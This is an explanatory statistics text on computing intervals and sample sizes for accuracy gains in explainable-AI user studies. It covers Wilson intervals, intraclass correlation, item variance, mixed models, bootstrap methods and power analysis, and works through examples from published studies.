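Let *n* be the number of answers and *p* the share of them that are right. A single answer, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent answers divides the variance by *n*, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If 67% of 900 answers are right, the standard error (SE) is √(0.67 × 0.33/900), or 1.6 percentage points. The simple 95% interval is *p* ± *z* × SE, where *z* = 1.96 because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. Here the interval is 67% ± 3.1 percentage points.

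This interval is unreliable when nearly every answer is right. The score of 100% on output units in the VITAL study is consistent with 42 right answers out of 42. The formula then gives a standard error of zero, as if the true accuracy were certainly 100%. For the medical experts who judged 27 of 30 passages correctly, the interval runs from 79% to 101%.

The simple interval can also be too narrow when accuracy is nowhere near 100%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the 95% interval contains the true value. If the true value is 50%, the interval contains it 95.1% of the time with 17 answers, 90.4% with 18 and 91.9% with 40. The rate jumps mainly because the number of right answers is always a whole number, so only certain intervals are possible. With 40 answers, the interval misses the true value about 8% of the time instead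 of 5%, even though you expect 20 right and 20 wrong answers and textbooks often say that five of each is enough.

The Wilson interval avoids most of these problems. It includes every possible true accuracy that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, and it calculates each standard error from the possible true accuracy instead of from *p*. With *x* for the number of right answers, solving for the limits gives:

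center = (*x* + *z*²/2)/(*n* + *z*²)

half-width = *z*√*n*/(*n* + *z*²) × √(*p*(1 − *p*) + *z*²/(4*n*))

Since *z*² is close to 4, the interval's center is almost the accuracy you would get by adding two right and two wrong answers to the data. For 27 out of 30, the center is 85.5% and the half-width is 11.1 points, so the interval runs from 74% to 97%. For 42 out of 42, it runs from 92% to 100%.

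Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, or a similar Bayesian one, for up to 40 answers. For larger samples they prefer the Agresti–Coull interval, which is easier to calculate because it puts the adjusted center into the simple formula. The Wilson interval is on average no wider than the simple one, and with 67% right out of 900 answers the two differ by less than 0.1 percentage points. The choice matters for small groups of experts and near-perfect scores, but hardly affects a typical crowdsourced accuracy.

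### The difference between two accuracies

Let *p*₁ and *n*₁ describe the group with the tool, and *p*₀ and *n*₀ the baseline group. The gain is *p*₁ − *p*₀. If the groups consist of different people, their errors are independent and the variances add up:

SE of the gain = √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*₀)

With 67% and 60% right out of 900 answers each, the standard error is 2.3 points and the interval is 7 ± 4.4 points.

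Readers often check whether two error bars overlap, which is too strict a test because the interval for the gain can exclude zero even when the bars touch or overlap a little. The occlusion study reports 67 ± 4% and 60 ± 3%, and these ranges meet at 63%. The margin on the 7-point gain is the square root of the sum of the squared margins, √(4² + 3²) = 5 points, so the interval runs from 2 to 12 points. Adding the two margins would give 7 ± 7 points, which is too wide because it is unlikely that one group scored far too high by chance while the other scored far too low.

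### Answers from the same person

The calculation so far treats the 900 answers in each condition as independent, but they came from 50 people with 18 trials each, and answers from the same person tend to be alike.

Let *k* be the number of people in a condition and *m* the number of trials per person, so that *n* = *km*. Write σ² for the variance of one answer, *p*(1 − *p*), and ρ for the intraclass correlation, which is the share of that variance due to stable differences between people. Two answers from the same person then have a covariance of ρσ². The variance of a person's total score is the sum of *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances:

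*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ² = *m*σ² × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Independent answers would give a variance of only *m*σ², so clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ and the standard error by the square root of that. The standard error is unchanged if ρ is 0, but if ρ is 1, each person is either always right or always wrong, and their 18 answers carry no more information than one. The table shows values in between for the occlusion study's 900 answers per condition.

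| Intraclass correlation ρ | Variance multiplied by | 900 answers are worth | Interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 900 independent answers | 7 ± 4.4 points |
| 0.02 | 1.34 | 672 | 7 ± 5.1 points |
| 0.05 | 1.85 | 486 | 7 ± 6.0 points |
| 0.10 | 2.70 | 333 | 7 ± 7.3 points |

Even these small correlations matter, because at an accuracy of about 63%, a ρ of 0.05 means that people's true accuracies have a standard deviation of 11 points. A given ρ matters more when each person answers more trials. In the first laboratory experiment by Borowski and colleagues, ten people answered 45 trials per condition. With a ρ of 0.05, their 450 answers would be worth 141 independent ones.

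Analysts don't need to know ρ if they calculate one accuracy score per person and treat these scores as the data. If the *k* scores have a standard deviation of *s*, the standard error of their average is *s*/√*k*. Because *s* reflects both chance on individual trials and differences in skill between people, this standard error already accounts for the clustering. The standard error of a gain between two groups is √(*s*₁²/*k*₁ + *s*₀²/*k*₀).

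Zimmermann and colleagues drew their error bars as two standard errors of the average across participants, so the margins of 4 and 3 points correspond to standard errors of 2 and 1.5 points. The standard error of the gain is √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5 points, and its confidence interval is 7 ± 4.9 points.

We can also estimate ρ from the error bars. With feature visualizations, a standard error of 2 points across 50 people implies a standard deviation of about 14 points in individual scores. If each person's 18 answers were independent, it would be about 11 points. The variance is therefore about 1.6 times as large as it would be under independence, which makes ρ about 0.04. Without references, scores varied slightly less than they would with independent answers, which suggests no clustering.

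This contrast between the groups may not be real. A margin published as 4 points could be anything from 3.5 to 4.5, which puts ρ between about 0.015 and 0.06. Everyone also judged the same 18 units, some easier than others. This makes people's total scores more alike than the formula for independent answers assumes, which hides some of the clustering.

With few people, *s* is itself uncertain, so 1.96 is too small a multiplier. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the t-distribution gives the right multiplier, which is 2.01 for 50 people, 2.26 for 10 and 2.78 for 5. The five machine-learning experts who used GradCAM in the study by Nguyen and colleagues averaged 68.0% with a standard deviation of 8.7 points. The interval for the average accuracy of experts like them is 68 ± 10.8%, but a multiplier of 1.96 would give 68 ± 7.6%.

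### The same people in both conditions

In a within-participant design, each person is tested with and without the tool. If someone's true accuracy is *a* without it and *a* + *g* with it, subtracting the first from the second leaves *g*, so differences in skill between people cancel out. The analyst calculates each person's gain, then divides the standard deviation of these gains by √*k*, where *k* is the number of people, to get the standard error of the mean gain.

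Suppose ρ is 0.05 in the occlusion task. Two groups of 50 different people then give a margin of 6.0 points. Having the same 50 people answer 18 trials in each condition would give a margin of 4.4 points with half as many participants, as long as the tool helped everyone equally. If it helps some people more than others, the individual gains vary more and the margin grows, as it should, because another sample might contain more or fewer of the people who benefit.

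The size of the improvement depends on how strongly a person's two scores correlate. The ten people in the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues scored 92 ± 2% with photographs and 82 ± 4% with feature visualizations, where the margins are again two standard errors. If we treat the scores as coming from separate people, with the multiplier for ten people, the difference is 10 ± 5.1 points. For paired scores with a correlation of *r*, the standard error is

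√(SE₁² + SE₀² − 2*r* × SE₁ × SE₀)

With an *r* of 0.5, the interval narrows to 10 ± 3.9 points. Readers cannot calculate this interval from the two averages and their error bars alone, so papers with this design should also report the standard deviation of the individual gains.

The drawback is that one condition has to come first. Suppose practice improves accuracy by *h* points in the second half. If everyone works without the tool first, as in the study by Hase and Bansal, a true gain of *g* is measured as *g* + *h*. If half the participants start with the tool, their measured gain is *g* − *h*, and the average over both orders is *g*. Practice still spreads out the individual gains, which widens the interval unnecessarily. Analysts can avoid this by averaging the gains separately for each order and then averaging the two results.

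Switching the order doesn't remove the bias if people keep using something specific they learned from the tool after it is gone. Participants who start with feature visualizations, for example, might learn that the machine tends to favor objects and keep applying that rule. Suppose the true gain is 7 points, but the half of participants who start with the tool keep 4 of them without it. Their measured gain is 3 points, the other half's is 7, and the average is 5. A narrow interval around 5 would be misleading. Comparing only the first half of each session removes the carry-over, but leaves a between-participant study with half the data.

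### Units as a sample

Using one score per person accounts for differences between people. But everyone in the occlusion study judged the same 18 units, and 18 others might have given a different gain. Zimmermann and colleagues picked the units at random because they wanted to draw conclusions about the network and could not feasibly test every unit, so the units are a sample, just as the participants are.

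Psychologists had this problem in experiments on words. Suppose people recognize 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. An analysis across participants can show that other people would probably also be faster with these nouns, but not that people recognize nouns faster in general, because the 20 nouns might include several easy ones. Herbert H. Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in a 1973 paper, and argued that researchers should treat their words as a random sample from the language. The blog post *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, republished on R-bloggers, traces the point back to a 1964 paper by Coleman and applies it to other materials such as faces, voices, pictures and logic problems.

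In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments in which the conditions did not really differ. In extreme cases, analyzing the results only by participants or only by items produced a significant difference at least ten times as often as it should have.

Clark's remedy was to combine the two analyses. The first calculates a standard error from one score per participant, and the second from one score per item. For a comparison of two conditions, his method, called min F′, is equivalent to using a combined standard error, the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. Forster and Dickinson found that this method is too cautious when participants or items vary little. This happens because random variation between trials contributes to both standard errors and is therefore counted twice.

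Items may matter less in the occlusion study than in the example with nouns and verbs, because every unit appeared in every condition and a hard unit lowered accuracy with and without the tool. In the example, no word was in both groups, so a few easy nouns would distort the comparison. Schuurman (2011) summarizes an argument by Raaijmakers and colleagues that an analysis across participants is sufficient when researchers have carefully matched or counterbalanced the items.

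That is true if units differ only in difficulty. If feature visualizations help with some units and not with others, the average gain also depends on which units the researchers sampled. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true gain across units and *q* the number of units. The variance of the measured gain then increases by τ²/*q*, and recruiting more people does not reduce this part. It disappears only if the conclusion is limited to the 18 units in the study, and few readers are interested in only those units.

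Comparing networks is more like comparing nouns with verbs, because each network has its own units. In their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues tested at least 84 units in each of nine networks. If the true accuracies for a network's units have a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two networks with 84 units each has a margin of error of at least 4.5 points, however many people take part. With only 18 units per network, the margin is at least 9.8 points.

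### A model with participants and units

A logistic mixed model handles people and units in one analysis. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008), in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*, explain the general approach and use simulations to show its advantages over older methods. For the occlusion study, the model would be:

log-odds of a right answer = β₀ + β₁*C* + *u*ᵢ + *w*ⱼ + *v*ⱼ*C*

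*C* is 1 with the tool and 0 without it, *i* stands for the participant and *j* for the unit.

| Term | Meaning | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | log-odds of a right answer without the tool, for a typical person and unit | sets the baseline |
| β₁ | change in the log-odds with the tool | measures the gain |
| *u*ᵢ | how much better or worse than average participant *i* is | allows for answers from the same person being alike |
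| *w*ⱼ | how much easier or harder than average unit *j* is | separates difficulty from the effect of the tool |
| *v*ⱼ | how much more or less than average the tool helps with unit *j* | widens the interval so that it applies to other units |

The model assumes that *u*, *w* and *v* each follow a normal distribution around zero, and it estimates how widely they vary. In the R package lme4, the formula is `correct ~ condition + (1 | participant) + (1 + condition | unit)`. A fuller model would also include terms for the ten photographs the study used per unit. In a within-participant study, the model also needs a term for how much the tool's benefit varies between people. The occlusion study can't estimate that term, because nobody worked both with and without the tool.

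Analysts often leave out the item-by-condition term, *v*ⱼ. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) argue against this in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, because models in their simulations generalized best when they included every such term that the design justifies. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) reply in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* that including every term protects against false positives but can make real effects harder to detect. Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) add in *Parsimonious Mixed Models* that the full model may be too complex for the data, in which case the software can fail to find a stable solution.

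For an accuracy gain, *v*ⱼ should be the last term dropped, because without it the interval describes only the units in the study. But 18 units are too few to estimate precisely how much the gain varies. Even if we could measure each unit's true gain perfectly, a standard deviation of 10 points among 18 units would be compatible with anything from about 7.5 to 15 points among all units. If the software estimates zero variation, that is weak evidence that the tool helps every unit equally.

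The MACO study's mixed model allowed for differences in skill and difficulty. If MACO also helps more with some classes than with others, the standard error of 0.13 is too small for a conclusion about classes outside the study. The gains were several times the standard error, so they could still be distinguishable from zero even if the benefit varied a good deal between classes.

A mixed model estimates the tool's effect in log-odds, and the same change in log-odds can mean very different gains in percentage points. A β₁ of 0.30, for example, raises accuracy from 60% to 67%, but from 90% to only 92.4%. To get a gain in points, analysts have to use the model to predict accuracy with and without the tool, then take the difference between the average predictions.

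### Bootstrap intervals and small numbers of units

A two-way bootstrap produces an interval directly in percentage points and does not assume a normal distribution. For the occlusion study, it would work like this:

1. In each condition, draw 50 participants at random from the 50 who took part. The same person can come up more than once.
2. Draw 18 units from the 18 in the same way, and use this draw for both conditions.
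3. Calculate the gain from the answers of these participants on these units, counting repeated people and units as often as they came up.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the gains form the interval.

The two-way bootstrap interval is often too wide. Resampling people and resampling units each reproduce the random variation in individual trials. Doing both counts the variance from individual trials about three times, which can make the interval up to 1.7 times as wide as it should be. If the answers in the occlusion study varied only because of this randomness, the margin would be about 7.5 points instead of 4.4. The method works better when each person answers several trials per unit, because the randomness then matters less compared with the differences between people and units.

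In their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues used a simpler bootstrap. They averaged the accuracy of 30 people on each unit and resampled these averages. This accounts for variation between units and chance in individual trials, but not for stable differences between people. Each participant judged 40 units of the same network, so an unusually good group would raise many averages at once. If people's true accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 points, differences between the 63 people who judged a typical network add a standard error of about 1 point.

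With fewer than about 20 units, a bootstrap interval can also be too narrow, because the bootstrap never draws a unit more extreme than those in the data. An interval based on the t-distribution is then better. The analyst calculates the gain for each unit, then divides the standard deviation of these gains by the square root of the number of units to get the standard error. For a 95% interval with 18 units, the margin on each side of the mean gain is 2.11 times the standard error. This method also misses stable differences between people, so in a between-participant study the analyst has to add the variance from those differences.

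A mixed model is the best choice when there are dozens of people and dozens of units. The bootstrap is useful for checking the model's result in percentage points, or for replacing the model when it doesn't fit. One score per person with a t-distribution is enough when the conclusion is only about the items in the study.

### The interval for the 7-point gain

The interval for the occlusion study depends mainly on how much the gain varies from unit to unit, which the study's published averages don't show. The table starts with the intervals calculated above and adds intervals for three possible values of τ.

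| What the interval allows for | Standard error | Gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 independent answers per condition | 2.3 points | 7 ± 4.4 | 2.6 to 11.4 |
| Differences between people, from the published error bars | 2.5 points | 7 ± 4.9 | 2.1 to 11.9 |
| People, and units with τ = 5 points | 2.8 points | 7 ± 5.4 | 1.6 to 12.4 |
| People, and units with τ = 10 points | 3.4 points | 7 ± 6.7 | 0.3 to 13.7 |
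| People, and units with τ = 15 points | 4.3 points | 7 ± 8.5 | −1.5 to 15.5 |

If τ is 10 points, for example, the standard error is √(2.5² + 10²/18) = 3.4 points. The interval includes zero if τ is above about 11 points.

The value of 10 points is an assumption for illustration. Zimmermann and colleagues write that accuracy for most units was similar across the five conditions, which suggests a smaller value. We can't determine τ from the few units with gains of about 20 points, because we would expect one or two of them by chance if the true gain were the same for every unit, and about three if τ were 10. The researchers have published their data, so anyone can fit a mixed model and replace the assumption with an estimate.

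That estimate would come from only 18 units. If the units were the only source of uncertainty about the standard error, the multiplier for τ = 10 would be 2.11 instead of 1.96, and the interval would be 7 ± 7.2 points, which just includes zero. The researchers also spread their sample evenly over layers and branches, so the true margin may be slightly smaller than these formulas give.

The published figures are also rounded. Accuracies of 67% and 60% out of 900 answers correspond to 599–607 and 536–544 right answers, so the gain could be anything from 6.1 to 7.9 points. The 68% in the paper's abstract would add another point. The error bars are rounded too, so the margin of 4.9 points could be anything from 4.2 to 5.6. For these 18 units, even the smallest gain with the widest margin stays above zero. For units in general, with a τ of 10, the lower limit of 0.3 points is smaller than the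 rounding error, so we can't tell from the published figures whether the exact limit is above or below zero.

These details matter less when the difference is larger. When the same researchers repeated the laboratory comparison on Mechanical Turk, photographs beat feature visualizations by 19 points. Both accuracies had a margin of 3 points, so the interval is 19 ± 4.2 points if we allow only for variation between people. The experiment had nine units, but even with a τ of 10 points the interval is 19 ± 7.7 points, which is still far from zero.

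None of these intervals accounts for systematic error, such as an error caused by the missing practice test in the group without references. They also apply only to the network tested, because a sample of one network gives no information about how much the gain varies between networks.

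## How many participants a small gain needs

Researchers can estimate the width of a confidence interval before they recruit anyone, and use it to work out how many participants they need. They usually aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the true gain is a specified size. For a 5-point gain in the occlusion task, this requires about 150 people per condition, three times as many as the occlusion study had.

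### The smallest gain worth detecting

The stated size should be the smallest gain that would matter. For a tool used at work, this depends on what the tool costs its users. In the second fraud study, analysts took 16 seconds longer per decision with SHAP than with the score alone. If an analyst's time costs $60 an hour, the extra time costs about 27 cents per decision. If an average mistake costs $20, the tool pays for itself once it prevents 1.3 mistakes per 100 decisions, which is a gain of 1.3 points. If an average mistake costs $5, the gain has to be 5.3 points.

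In the occlusion task, where nobody loses money, a simple rule can set the smallest gain worth detecting. Someone who always chose the copy whose main object is less covered would score 3 points higher than people without reference images. A smaller gain would be of little interest even if it were real, because telling participants the rule in one sentence might achieve as much.

Many researchers use a conventional effect size instead. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of conversational help for people who misread explanations, assumed a "medium" effect (*f* = 0.25) and arrived at 53 participants per condition, or 318 in total. With two groups, this effect is a difference of half a standard deviation. In the occlusion task, individual scores would have a standard deviation of about 16 points if ρ is 0.05, so a medium effect would be a gain of 8 points. With 45 trials per person instead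 of 18, scores would be less noisy and a medium effect would be a gain of 6.5 points. The convention does not establish whether a gain of either size would matter to anyone.

A study can be too small even when its researchers say how large an effect must be to matter. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared automatic scores for explanations with people's ratings, and describes correlations below 0.3 as of limited practical use. But the study had only 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, enough for 80% power if the correlation is at least 0.5. It had only 50–60% power to detect a correlation of 0.4, which is well above the 0.3 threshold.

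In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) warn that the smallest important effect may be larger than any effect that is likely to exist. They recommend also calculating power for a range of plausible effects, based on evidence from outside the study. A pilot is a poor source for this range because its estimate is noisy and researchers tend to follow up the pilots that look promising. Suppose someone plans a new occlusion study around the published gain of 7 points and recruits 76 people per condition. If the true gain is 4 points, which is well within the original study's uncertainty, the new study's power is 35%.

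### From a gain to a number of people

A gain is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates vary around the true gain, and 80% of them are higher than the true gain minus 0.84 standard errors. For 80% power, the true gain therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Putting this into the formula for the standard error of a difference, with equal groups, gives the number of independent trials per condition:

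*n* = 2.8² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

For a gain of 5 points over a 60% baseline, *p*₁ is 0.65 and *p*₀ is 0.60. The expression in square brackets is 0.2275 + 0.24 = 0.4675, so *n* is 7.85 × 0.4675/0.0025, or about 1,470 independent trials per condition. Researchers need more trials than this because answers from the same person are correlated. With 18 trials per person and a ρ of 0.05, they need 1.85 times as many, or about 2,720 trials from 151 people per condition.

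The table shows the number of people per condition for other gains and other values of ρ, always with 18 trials per person.

| True gain | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points (60% to 70%) | 20 | 27 | 37 | 53 |
| 7 points (60% to 67%) | 42 | 55 | 76 | 111 |
| 5 points (60% to 65%) | 82 | 110 | 151 | 221 |
| 3 points (60% to 63%) | 230 | 308 | 425 | 619 |

Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of people needed, because the formula divides by the square of the gain. The choice of ρ matters almost as much. A researcher who ignores clustering and recruits 82 people to detect a 5-point gain will have far less than 80% power if ρ is really 0.05. Aiming for 90% power instead of 80% raises the number needed from 151 to 202.

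Recruiting this many people is affordable on a crowdsourcing platform. The occlusion study paid $1.95 to each participant who was given reference images. At that rate, 302 people would cost about $590, and the 850 needed for a gain of 3 points would cost about $1,660. Platform fees and payments for rejected work would add to these totals.

### The limit on small groups of experts

Researchers who test experts often hope to make up for the small group by giving each person more trials, but each added trial helps less than the one before. A person's *m* trials are worth *m*/[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] independent ones, and this number never exceeds 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.05, the limit is 20 independent trials. A person's 18 trials are then worth 9.7 independent ones, 100 are worth 16.8, and 1,000 are worth 19.6.

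Five experts therefore provide at most as much information as 100 independent trials. At an accuracy of about 70%, the standard error is 4.6 points for one group of five and 6.5 points for the difference between two groups. The margin of error on the gain is then about 13 points, however long the experts work. Correcting for the small number of people raises it to about 15 points. The true gain would have to be roughly 20 points for the study to have 80% power.

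ρ is lower when experts are about equally skilled. If ρ is 0.02, the limit rises to 50 trials per person and the margin before the correction falls to 8 points, which is still too wide to detect a gain of a few points.

### Testing the same people in both conditions

A within-participant design removes this limit because differences in skill cancel out. Suppose each participant still answers 18 trials, nine with the tool and nine without it. If the tool helps everyone equally, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 155 people in total instead of 302. If the true gain varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, it takes 187.

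The advantage of testing everyone in both conditions is greater for experts, who can often do long sessions. Suppose each of ten experts answers 45 trials per condition, as in the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues, and their true gains have a standard deviation of 5 points. The margin of error is then about 7 points, or 8 with the correction for ten people. Splitting the ten experts into two groups of five would leave a margin of 13 points before the correction, even with unlimited trials. Testing them in both conditions still leaves too wide a margin to detect a gain of 3 points, and it risks carry-over between conditions.

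### More items instead of more people

The table of sample sizes assumes that the tool helps equally with every unit. If the gain varies between units, a study with few units may never reach 80% power, however many people take part. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) show this in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* for psychology experiments in which everyone responds to the same items. In one example, the effect is medium-sized, each condition uses half of the items, and differences between items account for 30% of the variance. By their formula, power levels off at about 20% with eight items and about 70% with 32.

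In the occlusion study, every unit appeared in every condition, so only variation in the gain across units matters. This variation adds τ²/*q* to the variance of the measured gain, where τ is the standard deviation of the true gain across units and *q* is the number of units. The table shows how many people per condition are needed to detect an average gain of 5 points when ρ is 0.05. Each person answers 18 trials, each on a different unit, and when there are more than 18 units, different people see different selections.

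| Units in the study | τ = 5 points | τ = 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 268 | impossible |
| 36 | 193 | 1,180 |
| 90 | 166 | 232 |
| 180 | 158 | 183 |

With 18 units and a τ of 10 points, power cannot exceed about 56%, even with a million participants. Going from 36 to 90 units would reduce the number of people needed per condition by almost 950. The extra units take no more of participants' time, and a program can generate the images for them, so in this task adding units is much cheaper than recruiting more people.

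According to Judd and colleagues, if a study has 300 people and 10 items, adding 10 items usually raises statistical power much more than adding 10 people, unless people vary far more than items. When responding is burdensome, researchers can also give different items to different groups of participants. For example, 30 people who each respond to 15 items can cover 45 items instead of 15 if they are split into three groups of ten. Choosing very similar items also raises power, but then the results apply only to items of that kind.

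Repeating a study with the same items does not remove this source of error. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* (2015) recommends drawing new items for a replication, and often more of them. Zimmermann and colleagues reused nine of the original units when they repeated the laboratory comparison on Mechanical Turk. This was a good test of whether crowdworkers behave like laboratory participants, but not of whether other units would give the same result.

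### Power analysis by simulation

A formula becomes awkward when both people and units vary and the analysis uses a mixed model. Researchers can instead simulate the whole study:

1. Choose an average accuracy, a true gain, and values for how much people, units and the gain vary.
2. Use these to generate random answers for a planned number of people and units.
3. Analyze the invented answers exactly as the real ones, and note whether the gain is significant.
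4. Repeat this about 1,000 times. The share of significant results is the power.
5. Change the number of people or units until the power reaches 80%.

With 1,000 repetitions, an estimated power of 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, which is precise enough for planning. The assumptions in the first step are a much larger source of error, so it makes sense to try several sets of them.

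Zimmermann and colleagues planned the Mechanical Turk repetition by running simulations in SIMR, an R package. They expected crowdworkers to give noisier answers than people in the laboratory, so they made cautious assumptions about variance, average accuracy and the size of the effect. They wanted an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as in the laboratory, and they estimated that this would require 130 people per condition.

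The simple formula gives a similar number. Half of the 10-point laboratory difference is 5 points, for instance a rise from 82% to 87%. To detect that with nine trials per person and a ρ of 0.05, it gives 128 people per condition. The close match is partly luck, since the researchers may have halved the effect on a different scale and assumed a different amount of variation.

The actual difference was 19 points, and for a difference that large the formula gives only 13 people per condition. But the researchers could not have known this in advance. Finding no difference would also have been informative with the larger sample, but not with 13 people per condition.

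### Sample sizes in published studies

Few researchers report this kind of planning. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies of explanations published between 2012 and mid-2022. In 194 of the papers (88%), they found no reason given for the sample size, not even a limited budget or a rule of thumb. Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 111 reported no power analysis. Samples tended to be larger in studies that justified their size.

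Of the 220 papers, 150 drew conclusions about users or people in general. Peters and Carman found no evidence that quantitative studies with such broad conclusions had larger samples (p = 0.061). This result is less firm than the finding about the lack of justification, because it is borderline and because broader conclusions were associated with larger samples when they excluded papers without peer review (p = 0.027).

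Some papers omit even the number of participants. Suh and colleagues found no count in 13 of the 128 explanation papers that reported a study with people, and only an approximate count in another three papers. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) excluded 19 papers because they lacked necessary details about the user study.

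Comparing a sample with what is normal in the field doesn't show that it is large enough. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) included a power analysis, but also notes that its 100 participants are more than usual, citing a 2016 survey of CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. In that survey, the median user study had 20 participants and three quarters had no more than 46. In a between-participant version of the occlusion task with a ρ of 0.05, 20 people split into two groups would give 80% power to detect only gains of about 18 points or more, and 46 people would give the same power for gains of about 12 or more. Many of the CHI studies had other aims, such as finding usability problems, for which 20 people may be enough.

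### Why significant results from small studies are too large

A small study will often miss a real gain. When it finds a significant one, the estimate is usually too high, because only a large estimate can reach significance. Gelman and Carlin call the average overstatement among significant results the exaggeration ratio. They also calculate how often a significant result has the wrong sign, which would make a helpful tool look harmful.

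With 50 people per condition, 18 trials each and a ρ of 0.05, the standard error of the gain is about 3.1 points, so a measured gain must be at least 6.1 points to be significant. If the true gain is 5 points, any significant measured gain will be larger than the true one.

| True gain | Power | Average size of significant results | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
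| 1 point | 6% | 7.4 points | 7.4 | 18% |
| 3 points | 16% | 7.7 points | 2.6 | 1% |
| 5 points | 36% | 8.2 points | 1.6 | below 0.1% |
| 7 points | 62% | 8.9 points | 1.3 | below 0.1% |
| 10 points | 91% | 10.6 points | 1.1 | below 0.1% |

Significant results from a study of this size will average 7 to 9 points whether the true gain is 1 point or 7, so the size of a significant result is little help in telling these two gains apart. The exact values depend on ρ. The occlusion study's own error bars imply a smaller standard error of 2.5 points, which gives a power of 52% and an exaggeration ratio of 1.4 for a true gain of 5 points.

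Gelman and Carlin apply the same calculation to a published claim that very attractive parents have more daughters. The study found a statistically significant difference of 8 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.3. But earlier research on sex ratios had mostly found differences of less than 1 or 2 points. If the true difference were 0.3 points, significant results from such a study would overstate it by a factor of 25 on average, and about 40% of them would have the wrong sign. The study's sample of almost 3,000 people was far too small to measure such a difference reliably.

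The power calculation needs an assumed true gain that comes from outside the study. A statistically significant estimate from the study itself is likely to be too high, so using it will usually make the study seem to have had enough power.

Exaggeration also depends on selecting results by significance. If researchers published every estimate, the average over many studies would be close to the true gain, even if each study were small. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, writes that he would not typically use these calculations himself because he doesn't want to summarize results by their significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, finds this surprising because the 2014 paper recommends that researchers do such calculations both before and after collecting data. The exaggeration ratio is still a useful warning for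 the many papers that emphasize their significant results.

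## Telling a real benefit from noise in a reported result

Readers can often recalculate a published study's main result. Group averages, standard deviations and group sizes are usually enough to check whether a tool's lead could be due to chance. Similar calculations can test claims that two tools are equally good, that experts benefit more, or that a tool helps with one kind of item.

### The interval for the difference

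In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, machine-learning experts were right 76.67% of the time with training images (six people) and 68.00% of the time with GradCAM heatmaps (five people). The researchers say in their introduction that training images are significantly more useful to experts, but they report no test of this in their results.

The standard deviations were 2.98 points with training images and 8.69 with GradCAM. The standard error of the 8.67-point lead is therefore

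√(8.69²/5 + 2.98²/6) = √(15.10 + 1.48) = 4.07 points

For small groups with unequal standard deviations, the multiplier comes from Welch's t-test and is 2.61 here. The 95% confidence interval is 8.67 ± 10.6 points, or about −2 to 19, and the p-value is 0.09.

The ordinary t-test, which assumes that both groups have the same true standard deviation, gives a different answer. Its interval runs from 0.2 to 17.2 points, with a p-value just under 0.05. But this result depends on how similar the training-image group's scores were. Each expert answered 30 questions, and the published figures imply that two of the six experts in that group got 22 right, two got 23 and two got 24. Six equally skilled people would normally differ more than that by chance alone, with a standard deviation of about 8 points. Nguyen and colleagues point out that scores varied three times as much with GradCAM, but that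 is about as much as chance predicts, so the other group's consistency was probably luck. A calculation that ignores the standard deviations and treats all 330 answers as independent gives a difference of 8.7 ± 9.7 points, a range that also includes zero.

The 34 lay people who worked with training images averaged 76.08%, and the 31 who worked with GradCAM averaged 72.58%. The same calculation gives a lead of 3.5 ± 3.5 points, with a p-value of 0.053. Nguyen and colleagues report a significant difference (p below 0.035) from a Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks instead of averages. When two reasonable tests fall on either side of 5%, calling a result significant is not very informative. Training images probably do work better than GradCAM on this task, but the lead could be anywhere from about zero to 7 points.

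### "Not significant" does not mean "equal"

In the occlusion study by Zimmermann and colleagues, people were right 67 ± 4% of the time with feature visualizations. If we take 66 ± 3% for photographs, the difference is 1 ± 5 points. This difference isn't significant, but photographs could still be 4 points better, or feature visualizations 6 points better. Either would be large compared with the 7 points that feature visualizations gained over no reference images.

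To show that two tools are about equally good, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests, one to show that the true difference is above the negative margin and one to show that it is below the positive margin. If both are significant at 5%, the tools are equivalent within that margin. Researchers can get the same answer more quickly by checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between the negative and positive margins.

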